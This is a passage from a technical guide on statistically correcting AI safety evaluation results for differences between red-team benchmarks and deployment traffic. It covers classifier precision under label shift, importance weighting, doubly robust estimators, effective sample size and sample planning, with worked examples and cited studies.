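For a safety classifier, the shares that most need correcting are often those of harmful and benign prompts. Take a classifier with 90% recall, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful prompts, and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it also flags 5% of benign ones. Its precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. If π is the harmful share,

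precision = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.05(1 − π)).

On a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, the classifier's precision is 0.45/0.475 = 94.7%. In traffic where 1% of messages are harmful, it is 0.009/0.0585 = 15.4%. Out of 10,000 messages in that traffic, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also 495 of the 9,900 benign ones, so about five of every six flags are false alarms.

Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate are the same in traffic as on the benchmark, so only measures that combine the two classes need correcting. The importance weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for each harmful prompt and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for each benign one. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it rises from 92.5% on the benchmark to 95.0% in traffic while precision falls sharply, and a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate in traffic.

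The classifier's own probabilities need the same correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, multiply the probability for each class by that class's weight and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the classifier learned from balanced data and gives a prompt a 90% probability of being harmful. In traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the corrected probability is

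(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 1.98 × 0.1) = 8.3%.

A rule that blocks everything above 50% would have blocked this prompt before the correction but not after it. The correction does not require retraining the classifier.

### Estimating an unknown harmful share

These corrections require the harmful share of the target, which evaluators usually don't know. They can estimate it from unlabelled traffic if they know the classifier's error rates. The share of prompts that the classifier flags is

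flagged share = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

If our classifier flags 13.5% of the traffic, the harmful share is (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 10%.

The raw flagged share, such as the 6.05% that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in WildChat, can be a poor substitute for π. If the tool had the error rates of our invented classifier, the real share would be 1.2%. With a false-positive rate of 1% instead, it would be 5.7%.

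When harmful prompts are rare, small errors in the assumed false-positive rate cause large errors in the estimated harmful share. With a true share of 1%, our classifier flags 5.85% of prompts. An evaluator who assumed a 4% false-positive rate would estimate a harmful share of 2.2%, and one who assumed 6% would get −0.2%, which is impossible. Measuring a 5% rate to within a fraction of a point takes thousands of benign prompts that resemble those in the traffic.

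Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the calculation to any number of classes, such as a list of harm types. They use a confusion matrix C, a table whose entry C_ij is the share of source examples that belong to class j and that the classifier assigns to class i. Let μ_i be the share of target examples assigned to class i, and w_j the unknown weight Q(y = j)/P(y = j). Under label shift,

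μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ.

In our example, with a balanced benchmark, the equation for flagged prompts is 0.135 = 0.45 w_harmful + 0.025 w_benign, and the equation for unflagged prompts is 0.865 = 0.05 w_harmful + 0.475 w_benign. Solving them gives a weight of 0.2 for harmful prompts and 1.8 for benign ones. Multiplying each weight by its class's 50% share of the benchmark gives target shares of 10% and 90%.

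The classifier may be inaccurate or biased, as long as its errors within each class stay the same. The source must contain every class that occurs in the target, and C must be invertible. Inversion fails if the classifier can't distinguish two classes, for instance if it assigns prompts about extremism and about violence to the same categories in the same proportions. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, or using the classifier's probabilities instead of its final decisions.

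Near-failures are harder to notice. Their error bound for the weights is, with high probability and enough labelled data,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (K/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where ŵ is the estimate of w, n is the number of labelled source examples, m the number of unlabelled target examples, k the number of classes and K a constant. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, is close to zero when the classifier barely separates some of the classes. Halving σ quadruples the bound. With two classes, the difference between recall and the false-positive rate has a similar role. At 90% and 5%, an error of one point in the flagged share changes the estimated harmful share by 1.2 points. At 40% and 30%, it would change it by ten.

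Estimated weights can also be negative for classes that are rare in the target. Lipton and colleagues set these to zero when they retrain a classifier. They recommend first checking whether the classifier's outputs are distributed differently in source and target, because correcting for a shift that hasn't happened only adds noise.

### Using the classifier's probabilities

Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the full probabilities. It looks for the class shares that make the unlabelled target data most likely, by means of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

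1. Start with the class shares of the source.
2. Correct each target example's probabilities for the current shares, as in the 8.3% example.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target examples, and use the averages as the new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

Suppose our classifier gives only two scores, a 94.7% probability of harm for flagged prompts and 9.5% for the others, both correct on the balanced benchmark. If 13.5% of the traffic is flagged, successive estimates of the harmful share fall from 50% to 21.0%, 13.5%, 11.4% and 10.6%, and settle at 10%. The confusion-matrix method gives the same answer, because two scores contain no more information than a yes or no. With finer scores, the likelihood method can use the difference between a borderline prompt and an obvious one. Its estimates also can't be negative.

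Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on balanced data and tested both methods on data with different class shares. The table shows averages over repeated runs.

| Data | True share | Likelihood method | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Artificial | 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Artificial | 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
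| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

The likelihood method was closer in every row except the one for liver disorders, though only slightly closer at 50%. But the comparison put the confusion matrix method at a disadvantage, because the researchers had calculated the matrix on the networks' training data. Classifiers usually make fewer errors on training examples, and a matrix that understates the errors pushes the estimates towards 50%. An evaluator should calculate the matrix on separate data.

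The likelihood method requires calibrated probabilities. Among source prompts with a score of 80%, for example, 80% must be harmful. Neural networks are often overconfident. If our classifier gave scores of 99% and 1% instead of 94.7% and 9.5%, the method would estimate a harmful share of 12.8% instead of 10%. In traffic with a true share of 1%, it would estimate 4.9%. The confusion-matrix method would get both shares right, because it uses only the flags and their measured error rates. According to *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022), the likelihood method no longer approximates maximum likelihood if the classifier is poor enough.

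Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the likelihood method converges on the true shares if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. The method therefore needs a calibrated classifier as well as one that can separate the classes. In tests on synthetic data and images, when the classifier was well calibrated, the method's mean squared error was between a half and a tenth of the confusion-matrix method's. They attribute the gap to the information the confusion-matrix method loses by reducing probabilities to a few categories.

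Recalibrating a classifier takes labelled source data. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration technique, makes all the scores more or less confident by a single factor. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that it leaves the average predictions systematically different from the true class shares, even without any shift. The likelihood method averages predictions, so this error carries into its estimate. The paper's remedy adds a separate correction for each class. Both methods remain in use, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes them as the state of the art among methods that need only a classifier's outputs.

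The confusion matrix is the obvious choice for an evaluator with a few thousand labelled prompts and a commercial safety classifier that returns only a flag. The likelihood method is better when the classifier returns probabilities and the evaluator can check their calibration. Neither method works if the harmful or benign prompts in traffic differ in kind from those in the test, with one partial exception. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) shows that the likelihood method still finds the true shares if both classes change but the ratio of each prompt's frequency among harmful prompts to its frequency among benign ones stays the same.

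### Errors in the target shares

An error in the target shares passes directly into the corrected failure rate. If Q̂(g) is the share used and Q(g) the true one, the resulting error is

Σ [Q̂(g) − Q(g)] R_g.

In the two-language example, the failure rates differ by 11 points, so each percentage point of error in language B's share changes the estimated overall failure rate by 0.11 points. If B's share is between 30% and 50%, the overall rate is between 7.3% and 9.5%. An evaluator can report that range alongside the main estimate.

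Shares from a sample of traffic have sampling error too. If an evaluator finds 40% language B in 400 random conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 4.8 points, which adds about half a point of uncertainty to the failure rate. Unlabelled conversations are usually easy to collect, so the evaluator can reduce this error by sampling more of them. It is harder to know whether last month's traffic, or another company's, has the right mix.

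### Errors in the subgroup labels

Evaluators often use a model to assign subgroups, as Kumar and colleagues did with harm types. Suppose a language detector recognises 90% of the language B prompts but also labels 5% of the language A prompts as B. In the dataset, it labels 135 prompts as B on average, 45 of which are A. The failure rate is then 11.3% instead of 15% among prompts labelled B, and 4.1% among those labelled A. Weighting these two rates by the true 60/40 split gives 7.0% instead of 8.4%, so mislabelling removes more than 40% of the correction.

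Using the same detector on the traffic doesn't cancel the error. It would label 39% of the traffic as B, giving a corrected rate of 6.9%. The error remains because a third of the prompts labelled B in the dataset are really A, compared with about 8% of those labelled B in the traffic. So group shift doesn't hold for the detector's labels, even if it holds for the real languages.

The reasoning that recovers the harmful share can also correct this. Given the detector's error rates, the true share of language B in the traffic is (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 = 40%. Each observed failure rate mixes the two real rates in known proportions (11.3% is two thirds of 15% plus one third of 4%), so the real rates can be calculated. This works only if the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the model's failures. A labeller that reads the response as well as the prompt could easily violate that condition, for example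 by assigning a harm type more readily when the response is harmful.

Checking the labels by hand may be simpler for a small subgroup. In this example, a person would have to read only the 135 prompts labelled B to remove the 45 mislabelled ones. The ten missed prompts would remain among the 865 labelled A, but they would hardly affect that group's failure rate.

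## Weights estimated from the prompts themselves

The methods above need a list of subgroups and their shares in the target. An evaluator who has neither, but has a sample of target prompts, such as a few thousand logged messages, can estimate the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) from the text of the prompts, without labelling any of the target sample. This assumes covariate shift, under which each prompt is as likely to draw a harmful response in the target as in the test.

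### From a classifier's odds to weights

One method trains a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart:

1. Combine n_P source prompts with n_Q target prompts, and mark each with the set it came from.
2. Train a classifier that gives each prompt x a probability c(x) of having come from the target.
3. Convert that probability to odds, c(x) / (1 − c(x)).
4. Multiply the odds by n_P / n_Q.

The odds are the number of target prompts for each source prompt of the same kind, so they depend on the sizes of the two samples as well as on the distributions:

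c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = n_Q Q(x) / (n_P P(x)).

Step 4 cancels the sample sizes and leaves w(x).

In the two-language example, the source has 900 prompts in language A and 100 in language B. Suppose the evaluator also has 10,000 target prompts, 6,000 in A and 4,000 in B. A classifier that uses only the language gives a B prompt a 4,000/4,100 = 97.6% probability of coming from the target, which is odds of 40. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of source to target sample sizes, 1,000/10,000, gives a weight of 4. For an A prompt, the odds are 6.67 and the weight is 0.667. These weights equal the post-stratification weights, but the evaluator didn't need to supply the language shares to get them.

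In *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) prefer this approach to estimating Q(x) and P(x) separately, because there are many good ways to estimate a probability from a large number of features but few to estimate a density. The probabilities must be calibrated, though, and small errors near 100% change the weights a great deal. If the classifier gave B prompts a probability of 99% instead of 97.6%, their weight would be 9.9 instead of 4. A flexible classifier can also memorise its training prompts, so each source prompt's weight should come from a classifier trained on other prompts.

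### Fitting the ratio directly

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Mandoline*, review three alternatives that skip the classifier. Kernel mean matching describes each prompt by a list of features φ(x) and looks for weights that give the source the same average features as the target. It minimises

‖ (1/n_P) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/n_Q) Σ φ(x_j) ‖²,

where the first sum runs over source prompts and the second over target prompts.

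The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, fits a function r(x) that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q(x) to r(x)P(x). This means maximising the average of log r(x) over the target prompts while keeping the average of r(x) over the source prompts at 1. A common choice is r(x) = exp(δ·φ(x))/Z, where δ holds one coefficient per feature and Z keeps the average at 1. At the best δ, every feature has the same average in the weighted source as in the target. If the features only indicate a prompt's language and harm type, the weights are the same as those from raking.

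Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error of r(x) itself. The true w(x) is unknown, but expanding the square removes the need for it:

Σ P(x) [r(x) − w(x)]² = Σ P(x) r(x)² − 2 Σ Q(x) r(x) + constant,

because P(x)w(x) = Q(x). The evaluator can estimate the first sum from source prompts and the second from target prompts. With language as the only feature, KLIEP and least squares both return the weights 0.667 and 4.

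### Why raw text defeats these methods

Language is a single feature with two values, but a prompt's text has thousands of features, and two sets of prompts nearly always differ on some of them. Kumar and colleagues' classifier told training prompts from benchmark prompts almost perfectly. The more accurate such a classifier is, the less useful its weights are. Suppose it correctly classifies 98% of the prompts in each set. It then mistakes only 2% of source prompts for target prompts, and each of these gets a weight of 0.98/0.02 = 49, while the rest get about 0.02. In a set of 1,000, 20 prompts carry 98% of the weight, so the effective sample size is about 21.

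With perfect separation, no source prompt resembles the target, so the true weight of every source prompt is zero. The weights a program returns then depend on its settings, such as how strongly it penalises large coefficients.

The feature that separates the traffic from the source prompts may have nothing to do with harm. Suppose every message in the traffic starts with a lower-case letter, but only two of the 1,000 source prompts do. Those two prompts get a weight of 500 each and the others get zero, so the estimated failure rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Chen and colleagues simulated a case like this by adding an irrelevant feature that all target examples had and few source examples did. As the feature became rarer in the source, the classifier method's error grew larger than the error with no correction.

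A high separation score can therefore reflect either a superficial difference between the sets or one that weighting can't correct. If the sets differ only in capitalization, the evaluator can remove that difference and try again. If every target prompt is the tenth turn of a conversation and every source prompt is a first turn, the source contains no evidence about the target and no weights will help. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator has to check which features the classifier uses.

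### Mandoline

Chen and colleagues' solution is to estimate the weights from a few features that the evaluator considers relevant. The evaluator writes "slicing functions", each of which answers a yes-or-no question about an example, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". The procedure then has five steps:

1. Apply the slicing functions to every source and target example.
2. Split the source examples into two halves.
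3. Fit log-linear KLIEP weights to the slices, using the first half of the source and the whole target sample. The evaluator can include extra terms for pairs of slices that tend to occur together.
4. If a slicing function makes mistakes, supply its estimated error rates, which the fitting procedure uses to correct for them.
5. Compute the weighted average result on the second half of the source.

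Mandoline's error bound has three parts. The first is bias from relevant differences that no slice captures, and the second is bias from wrong error rates in step 4. The third comes from limited data and is proportional to the largest weight and to 1/√n, where n is the number of source examples. Yes-or-no slices keep the largest weight finite, while weights on raw text can be unbounded. Using slices therefore adds some bias but greatly reduces variance, which is a good trade only if the slices are well chosen.

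In the experiments, the methods estimated a model's accuracy on target data without seeing the labels, which the researchers had. The table shows the average error of these estimates in percentage points.

| Method | Blurry faces | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 |
| Classifier odds | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 |
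| Least squares | 1.76 | 0.39 | 6.4 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 |

In the face test, blurry images made up 1% of the source and 30% of the target, and the only slice was a label for blurriness. With one accurate slice, Mandoline is just post-stratification, so its success there mainly shows the value of knowing what has changed.

The toxic-comment test is the closest to safety evaluation, since its model labels comments as toxic or not. The researchers made the target by resampling comments to change how often they mentioned each of eight identity groups, such as women. The target therefore differed from the source in little except the group proportions, and overlap was not a problem. The plain classifier method beat Mandoline on this test. Replacing the group labels with keyword searches left Mandoline's error about the same, at 0.10 points.

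The sentence-pair test is more like comparing a harm benchmark with real traffic, because its source and target, SNLI and MNLI, are two separately built datasets. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The slices were based on the model's answer and how uncertain it was. Across eight models, Mandoline's largest error was 5.9 points, compared with 15.6 for no correction and 17.9 for classifier odds. On a simpler version with two answers instead of three, all three standard weighting methods did worse than no correction (3.3 to 3.7 points against 3.0), and Mandoline's error was 1.6. A red-team evaluator could define similar slices by running the model on the target prompts and recording whether it refused.

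The accuracy of the estimate depends on the choice of slices. In a harder test with a third dataset, HANS, using one slice left an error of 16.9 points, and adding more reduced it to 11.8, 6.9 and finally 5.9. The researchers could measure this improvement because they had the target labels. An evaluator without those labels could have stopped at the first slice and reported a figure that was off by about 17 points.

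The same test also suggests that labelling a small random sample of traffic and adding it to the red-team set could reduce the error. The source in the test included 1% of HANS, with its labels. A classifier based on the language model BERT identified those examples perfectly, and its weights gave an error of only 1.2 points. Perfect recognition helped because the source contained target examples, and the classifier in effect put all the weight on them.

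### Predicting a new benchmark's score from an old one

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, used weights computed from raw text to predict a language model's score on a new benchmark that nobody had yet run. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers with BERT and trained two importance-weighted autoencoders, neural networks that estimate how probable an input is. They trained the first on the prompts from an old benchmark and the second on those from the new one. They then weighted each old prompt by its probability under the second network divided by its probability under the first. The predicted score was the weighted average of the scores on the old prompts.

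To control extreme weights, they lowered every weight above the 90th percentile to the value at that percentile, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This clipping reduces variance but adds bias.

The tests used four CodeLlama models and two sets of programming tasks, with 1,140 and 992 prompts. Each set served once as the old benchmark and once as the new one. The average error was 1.1 points on a 100-point measure of how closely the generated code matches a reference solution. The errors were 2.2 and 2.1 points for the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, which was measured for only one model.

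These errors are small, but the error without weighting may have been small too. Shi and colleagues don't report the error of an unweighted average, but two of their baselines, linear and ridge regression, had errors of exactly equal size and opposite sign in both directions, as an unweighted average would. If these baselines were in effect unweighted averages, the average error without weighting would have been about 1.7 points, and the weights reduced it by only 0.6 points.

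That small gain also depended on the settings. With the four other clipping levels they tried, the average error was between 2.2 and 2.8 points, worse than the presumed average error without weighting. They appear to have chosen to clip at the 90th percentile by comparing errors on the same benchmarks they were predicting, which an evaluator with no target labels can't do. With only 100 prompts in each set, the average error rose to 10 points.

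Shi and colleagues did not test a safety task. The closest task scored security flaws in generated code, with errors of about 4 points. The errors in the two directions were almost equal and opposite, so the weights probably changed the raw average very little. A harm benchmark would add another difficulty, because the prediction assumes that both benchmarks would judge the same response the same way, and different harm benchmarks may use different judges.

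### Combining weights with a model of the outcome

An evaluator can also avoid weights by predicting the outcome. Let m(x) be a model's estimate of the probability that prompt x draws a harmful response. It could be a statistical model trained on the labelled source prompts, perhaps with an automatic judge's verdict on each response as one of its inputs. Averaging m(x) over the target prompts gives an estimated failure rate. If m is wrong, the resulting shortfall is

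Σ Q(x) [f(x) − m(x)] = Σ P(x) w(x) [f(x) − m(x)].

The right-hand side is a weighted average over the source, where the true outcomes y are known. Estimating it there and adding it to the model's average gives the doubly robust estimator:

(1/n_Q) Σ m(x_j) + (1/n_P) Σ ŵ(x_i) [y_i − m(x_i)],

where the first sum runs over target prompts, the second over source prompts, and ŵ is the estimated weight. If we treat m and ŵ as fixed, the estimator's average error is

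Σ P(x) [ŵ(x) − w(x)] [f(x) − m(x)].

Each term multiplies an error in the weights by an error in the outcome model, so the sum is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is correct everywhere.

In the two-language example, the true failure rates are 4% and 15%, and the target rate is 8.4%. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 5% and 10%, and the weights are 0.8 and 2.8 instead of the correct 0.667 and 4.

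| | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the outcome model is wrong | 7.0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Only the weights are wrong | 8.4% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Both are wrong | 7.0% | 7.1% | 7.7% |

When the weights and the outcome model are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is closer to the truth here, but that isn't guaranteed. Weights that are too high by 30 or 40 can turn a small error in the outcome model into a large error in the estimate.

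Morrison and colleagues prove that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true target value as the samples grow, if three main conditions hold:

- Covariate shift holds.
- Every kind of input found in the target can occur in the source.
- Either the outcome model or the model behind the weights approaches the truth, though not necessarily both.

They also need some technical conditions, which mostly limit how extreme the weights and how complex the models can be. Double robustness protects only against failures of the third condition. Where the source has no examples like those in the target, the outcome model has to extrapolate and has no nearby residuals to correct it.

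Their simulations agreed with the theory. The uncorrected estimate was 12% too low, and the doubly robust estimate was unbiased when either model was right but biased when both were wrong. They also used the methods to extend a lung-cancer prediction model's results from a clinical trial to the American population eligible for screening. Weighting gave a standard error 12% larger than the doubly robust estimator's. The outcome model alone had the smallest standard error, so protecting against a wrong model reduces precision.

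Besides consistency, trustworthy confidence intervals require the typical error in the weights times the typical error in the outcome model to shrink faster than 1/√n (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025, *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*). Each error can then shrink about as slowly as n^(−1/4), which is realistic for machine-learning models, whereas weighting alone needs weights that converge at the much faster 1/√n rate. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) derives an error bound for training a predictor that includes the same product, along with sampling-error terms that grow with the largest allowed weight.

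The two models must also not be trained on the examples they correct. Guerdan and colleagues use cross-fitting, which divides the source data into several parts. For each part, they train both models on the other parts and compute the estimate on the part left out, then average the results.

Their experiments include safety data from DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people from different backgrounds rated for harmfulness, on a scale of 1 to 4 in these tests. The source conversations contained one type of harm, and the target conversations contained several. The experiments also use PRISM, which contains general conversations rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100. The researchers also changed the mix of raters and simulated some of them dropping out, so the weights had to correct for both. They represented each conversation by 15 numbers derived from its text. Coverage is how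 often a 95% confidence interval contained the true mean rating.

| Method | DICES error | DICES coverage | PRISM error | PRISM coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.10 | 0% | 1.30 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0.17 | 7% | 25.49 | 0% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.05 | 4% | 0.83 | 2% |
| Doubly robust, two-part weights | 0.05 | 32% | 0.68 | 82% |
| Doubly robust, least-squares weights | 0.02 | 86% | 0.46 | 93% |

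Weighting alone was worse than no correction on both datasets. This may be partly because the researchers used the plain estimator, not the self-normalised one, so weights that don't average 1 push the estimate up or down. The last two rows differ only in the weights. The two-part version separately estimates the density ratio and the chance that a rater finishes, then divides the first by the second. The last row fits the combined weight directly with the least-squares objective.

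These results are encouraging, but the data are partly artificial. GPT-5 produced the "human" ratings for PRISM, and in the main tests the researchers created the automatic judge's scores by adding errors to the ratings. Real language-model judges' scores correlated with the DICES ratings at only 0.23 to 0.43, and coverage was better with the more accurate judges. Even the best method's intervals missed the true DICES mean 14% of the time, nearly three times as often as they should. The target was also an average rating of existing conversations, so nobody has yet shown that the method can recover a deployment failure rate from a red-team set.

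### Checks on estimated weights

Several checks need no target labels, and an evaluator should run them before looking at the weighted failure rate.

- Measure how well a classifier separates source from target on prompts it didn't train on. A score near 0.5, no better than guessing, suggests there is little to correct, and a score near 1 means that overlap is missing on some feature, which someone should identify by reading the prompts.
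- Average the unnormalised weights over held-out source prompts. The true weights average 1 when the source covers the whole target, and less when part of the target has no counterpart. KLIEP and self-normalisation force the average to 1 and so hide this problem.
- Compare the weighted source with the target on language, harm type, prompt length and other features that played no part in fitting the weights.
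- Find out what share of the total weight belongs to the heaviest 1% of prompts, and read those prompts. If they are odd in some irrelevant way, the weights are probably picking up formatting.
- Read the target prompts to which the classifier gives probabilities higher than any source prompt receives. The corrected rate says little about them, and the evaluator should report how common they are.
- Repeat the estimate with another method, other features and another clipping level. Shi and colleagues' average error doubled when only the clipping level changed.
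- Split the source into an artificial source and target with different mixes, hide the artificial target's labels, and see whether the method recovers its failure rate. Morrison and colleagues did this with their trial data. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because the real shift may be larger or of another kind.

The evaluator should also decide in advance which results would rule out publishing a weighted figure. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied question-answering systems that must answer a minimum share of target questions while keeping errors below a limit. They proved that if the evaluator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can certify that a system meets both requirements for every possible shift, however large the samples. Certification becomes possible if the evaluator fixes a set of subgroups beforehand and group shift holds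 for them. In 1,024 simulated settings, their procedure issued a certificate in 583 when given the true weights and in eight when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. On a real shift between two question-answering datasets, the procedure issued no certificate.

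## Small subgroups, rare harms and the precision of weighted results

Weighting makes some examples count for more than others, so chance has more influence on the result. In the two-language example, 40% of the weight in the corrected failure rate of 8.4% comes from only 100 prompts in language B.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision as the weighted set:

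ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The 900 prompts in language A each have a weight of 0.667, and the 100 in language B each have a weight of 4. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 400 + 1,600 = 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,000 = 500. When the weights average 1, as they do here, this formula is the same as n / (1 + Var(w)). The variance is 1, so the effective sample size is half the actual one.

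The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new prompts. According to *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, the standard error of a weighted estimate shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size, not of n. For the 8.4% estimate, this suggests √(0.084 × 0.916 / 500) = 1.24 percentage points. We can also calculate the standard error directly from the subgroups:

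SE² = Σ Q(g)² R_g (1 − R_g) / n_g,

where n_g is the number of prompts in subgroup g. This gives 1.48 points, compared with 0.70 for the raw rate of 5.1%.

Language B accounts for 93% of the squared standard error. Even unlimited new language A prompts would only reduce the standard error from 1.48 to 1.43 points. Reweighting does not change language B's own failure rate of 15% or its standard error of 3.6 points, because all language B prompts have the same weight, which cancels.

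### Why the effective sample size can mislead

The two standard errors differ because the effective sample size depends only on the weights, not the outcomes. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reconstructs the derivation of the formula and finds that it drops a term. The missing term is large when the heavily weighted examples also have the most variable outcomes, as in language B, where failures are more common. The effective sample size is 500, but the 1,000 weighted prompts give only as much precision as about 350 prompts drawn from the target. If the two languages swapped failure rates, the weights and the effective sample size would stay the same, but the weighted prompts would give as much precision as about 840 from the target.

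*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes Owen's version of the formula, which first multiplies each weight by the size of the outcome. Harmless responses count as zero, so only the 51 failures remain, and they are equivalent to about 28 equally weighted ones. An estimate based on 28 failures has a relative error of about 1/√28 = 19%, or 1.6 points here, close to the direct calculation.

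*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) lists other summaries based only on the weights, such as one that uses entropy, which gives about 730 in this example, and the total weight divided by the largest weight, which gives 250. Like effective sample size, they can show when a few weights dominate, but they don't reflect how similar the examples are, so a hundred rewordings of one request count as 100 examples. They are also unaffected by missing subgroups. An English-only benchmark with equal weights has a perfect effective sample size, even if half the target traffic is in other languages.

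### Clipping the largest weights

Clipping, or capping the largest weights, makes the estimate less variable but moves it back towards the source mix. The table shows the results for the two-language example when the evaluator caps language B's weight and divides by the new total weight. The last column is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error.

| Largest weight | Effective sample size | Estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical error (points) |
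|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no cap) | 500 | 8.4% | 0 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 623 | 7.7% | −0.7 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 800 | 6.8% | −1.7 | 1.02 | 1.94 |
| 1 (no weighting) | 1,000 | 5.1% | −3.3 | 0.70 | 3.37 |

A cap of 3 barely changes the typical error, and a cap of 2 increases it. In the table, the effective sample size keeps rising as the cap falls, so an evaluator who chose the cap to maximize it would apply no correction.

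Clipping is more useful with less data, because a smaller sample increases the standard error but not the bias from clipping. With 90 prompts in language A and ten in B, the typical error is 4.7 points with uncapped weights and 3.6 with weights capped at 2. Ignoring the weights would give 4.0 points, so in a sample this small the full correction is less accurate than no correction.

These calculations use the true failure rates, which the evaluator doesn't know. The bias from clipping depends on the failure rate in the heavily weighted subgroup, which is also the least certain. When the model fails more often on that subgroup than on the rest, as here, clipping makes it look safer than it is. Evaluators should therefore set the cap in advance, like the weights, and publish the unclipped estimate as well.

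### When the test finds no failures

If the model had not failed on any of the 100 language B prompts, its estimated failure rate would be 0%, and the formula above would give a standard error of zero. That would be far too confident. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give an exact upper limit for medical trials with no adverse events:

1 − α^(1/n),

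where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With n = 100, the limit is 2.95%, so a clean result still allows a failure rate of about 3%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies within subgroups such as age groups.

Weighting changes the upper limit on the overall failure rate. Suppose all 1,000 prompts in the two languages drew harmless responses. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the source mix, but language B could still have a failure rate of 3%. Because language B makes up 40% of the target mix, that would produce an overall rate of 1.2%. Dividing the total weight by the largest weight gives 250, and 3/250 is the same 1.2% limit. Using the ordinary effective sample size of 500 would give 0.6%, half the correct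 limit.

Carter and Woolson also use the formula in reverse to plan a study. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients receive an added treatment and none suffers this loss, that is enough to show with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. Ruling out lower rates takes much larger samples. At 95% confidence, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 results with no failures, a figure Kaur also gives, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. An evaluator who wants such a limit for each of ten languages needs that many prompts in every language.

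### Planning the sample instead of reweighting it

An evaluator who hasn't yet collected the prompts can avoid most of this loss of precision. For a fixed total, the standard error of the overall rate is smallest when the number of prompts in each subgroup is proportional to

Q(g) √(R_g (1 − R_g)).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who developed it in 1934. It assigns more prompts to subgroups that are more common in the target or have more variable outcomes. Target share times standard deviation is 0.118 for language A and 0.143 for language B, so A gets about 452 prompts and B gets 548.

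| Prompts in A and B | Standard error, overall rate (points) | Standard error, language B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 1.48 | 3.6 |
| 600 and 400 | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| 452 and 548 | 0.82 | 1.5 |

With the original 90/10 mix, the evaluator would need about 3,200 prompts to match the precision of the best allocation. Unlike reweighting, planned sampling also makes the estimated failure rate for language B more precise. The best allocation still needs weights (1.33 for A and 0.73 for B) because it oversamples language B.

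The evaluator must know the target shares, be able to identify each prompt's subgroup before testing it, and know roughly what the failure rates are. The last requirement is the least demanding. An evaluator who swapped the two failure rates would choose 732 prompts in A and 268 in B, and would still get a standard error of 0.97 points. A small pilot test is usually enough to avoid this mistake. If prompts in one language cost more to write, dividing each subgroup's value by the square root of its cost per prompt gives the best allocation for a fixed budget.

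The best allocation also depends on the target. A sample planned for ordinary traffic may contain very few prompts from a rare subgroup, so an evaluator who also wants to report results for the worst subgroup should set a minimum number of prompts for each subgroup.

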